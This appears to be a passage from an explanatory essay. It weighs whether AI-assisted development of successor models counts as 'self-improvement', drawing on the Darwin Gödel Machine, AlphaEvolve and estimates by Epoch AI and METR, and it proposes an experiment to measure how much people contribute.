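Researchers disagree about whether the larger loop counts as self-improvement. It does not meet Lermen's definition, which requires a system to rewrite the algorithm it is running on, or Favaro and Clark's, which requires full autonomy.

The best argument for counting it as self-improvement is that people also choose the goals in the small loops. They selected SWE-bench for the Darwin Gödel Machine and wrote the scoring scripts for AIDE². If human goals ruled out self-improvement, almost none of the systems in the census would qualify. The feedback also doesn't depend on who sets the goals. If a better model speeds up work on its successor, and that successor speeds up work on the next, progress can accelerate while people still approve every step. People who reserve the term for fully autonomous systems may notice the acceleration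 late.

The argument against counting it is that the improvement comes partly from people. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and few people would say that the computers improved themselves. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the goal once and the agents then produced 80 rounds of changes. In a company, people keep intervening when they notice a suspicious result, abandon a line of research or supply the idea that makes an experiment worthwhile. If the models cannot yet replace those contributions, as Epoch AI's test suggests, then calling the process "self-improvement" credits the AI with work that people did. It also obscures a practical difference, because a loop that needs human decisions can move only as fast as people make them and stops without them.

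As with AlphaEvolve and Gemini, the conclusion depends on what counts as the system. If it is the whole company, METR's estimate suggests that the self-improvement loop is becoming recursive. This description is more useful for forecasting how fast AI will advance. If the system is the model alone, the model is one contributor to its successor, along with people and other programs. That description is more informative about what AI can do by itself.

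Whether a process counts as self-improvement depends less on who sets the goal than on who does the work that follows. A person who specifies a benchmark and leaves for a week has contributed far less to the result than one who chooses each experiment. Researchers could measure that contribution by comparing runs of the same project in which people choose the experiments with runs in which agents do, using the same starting model and computing budget. If the results were equally good, the human choices would no longer be a strong reason not to call the process self-improvement.
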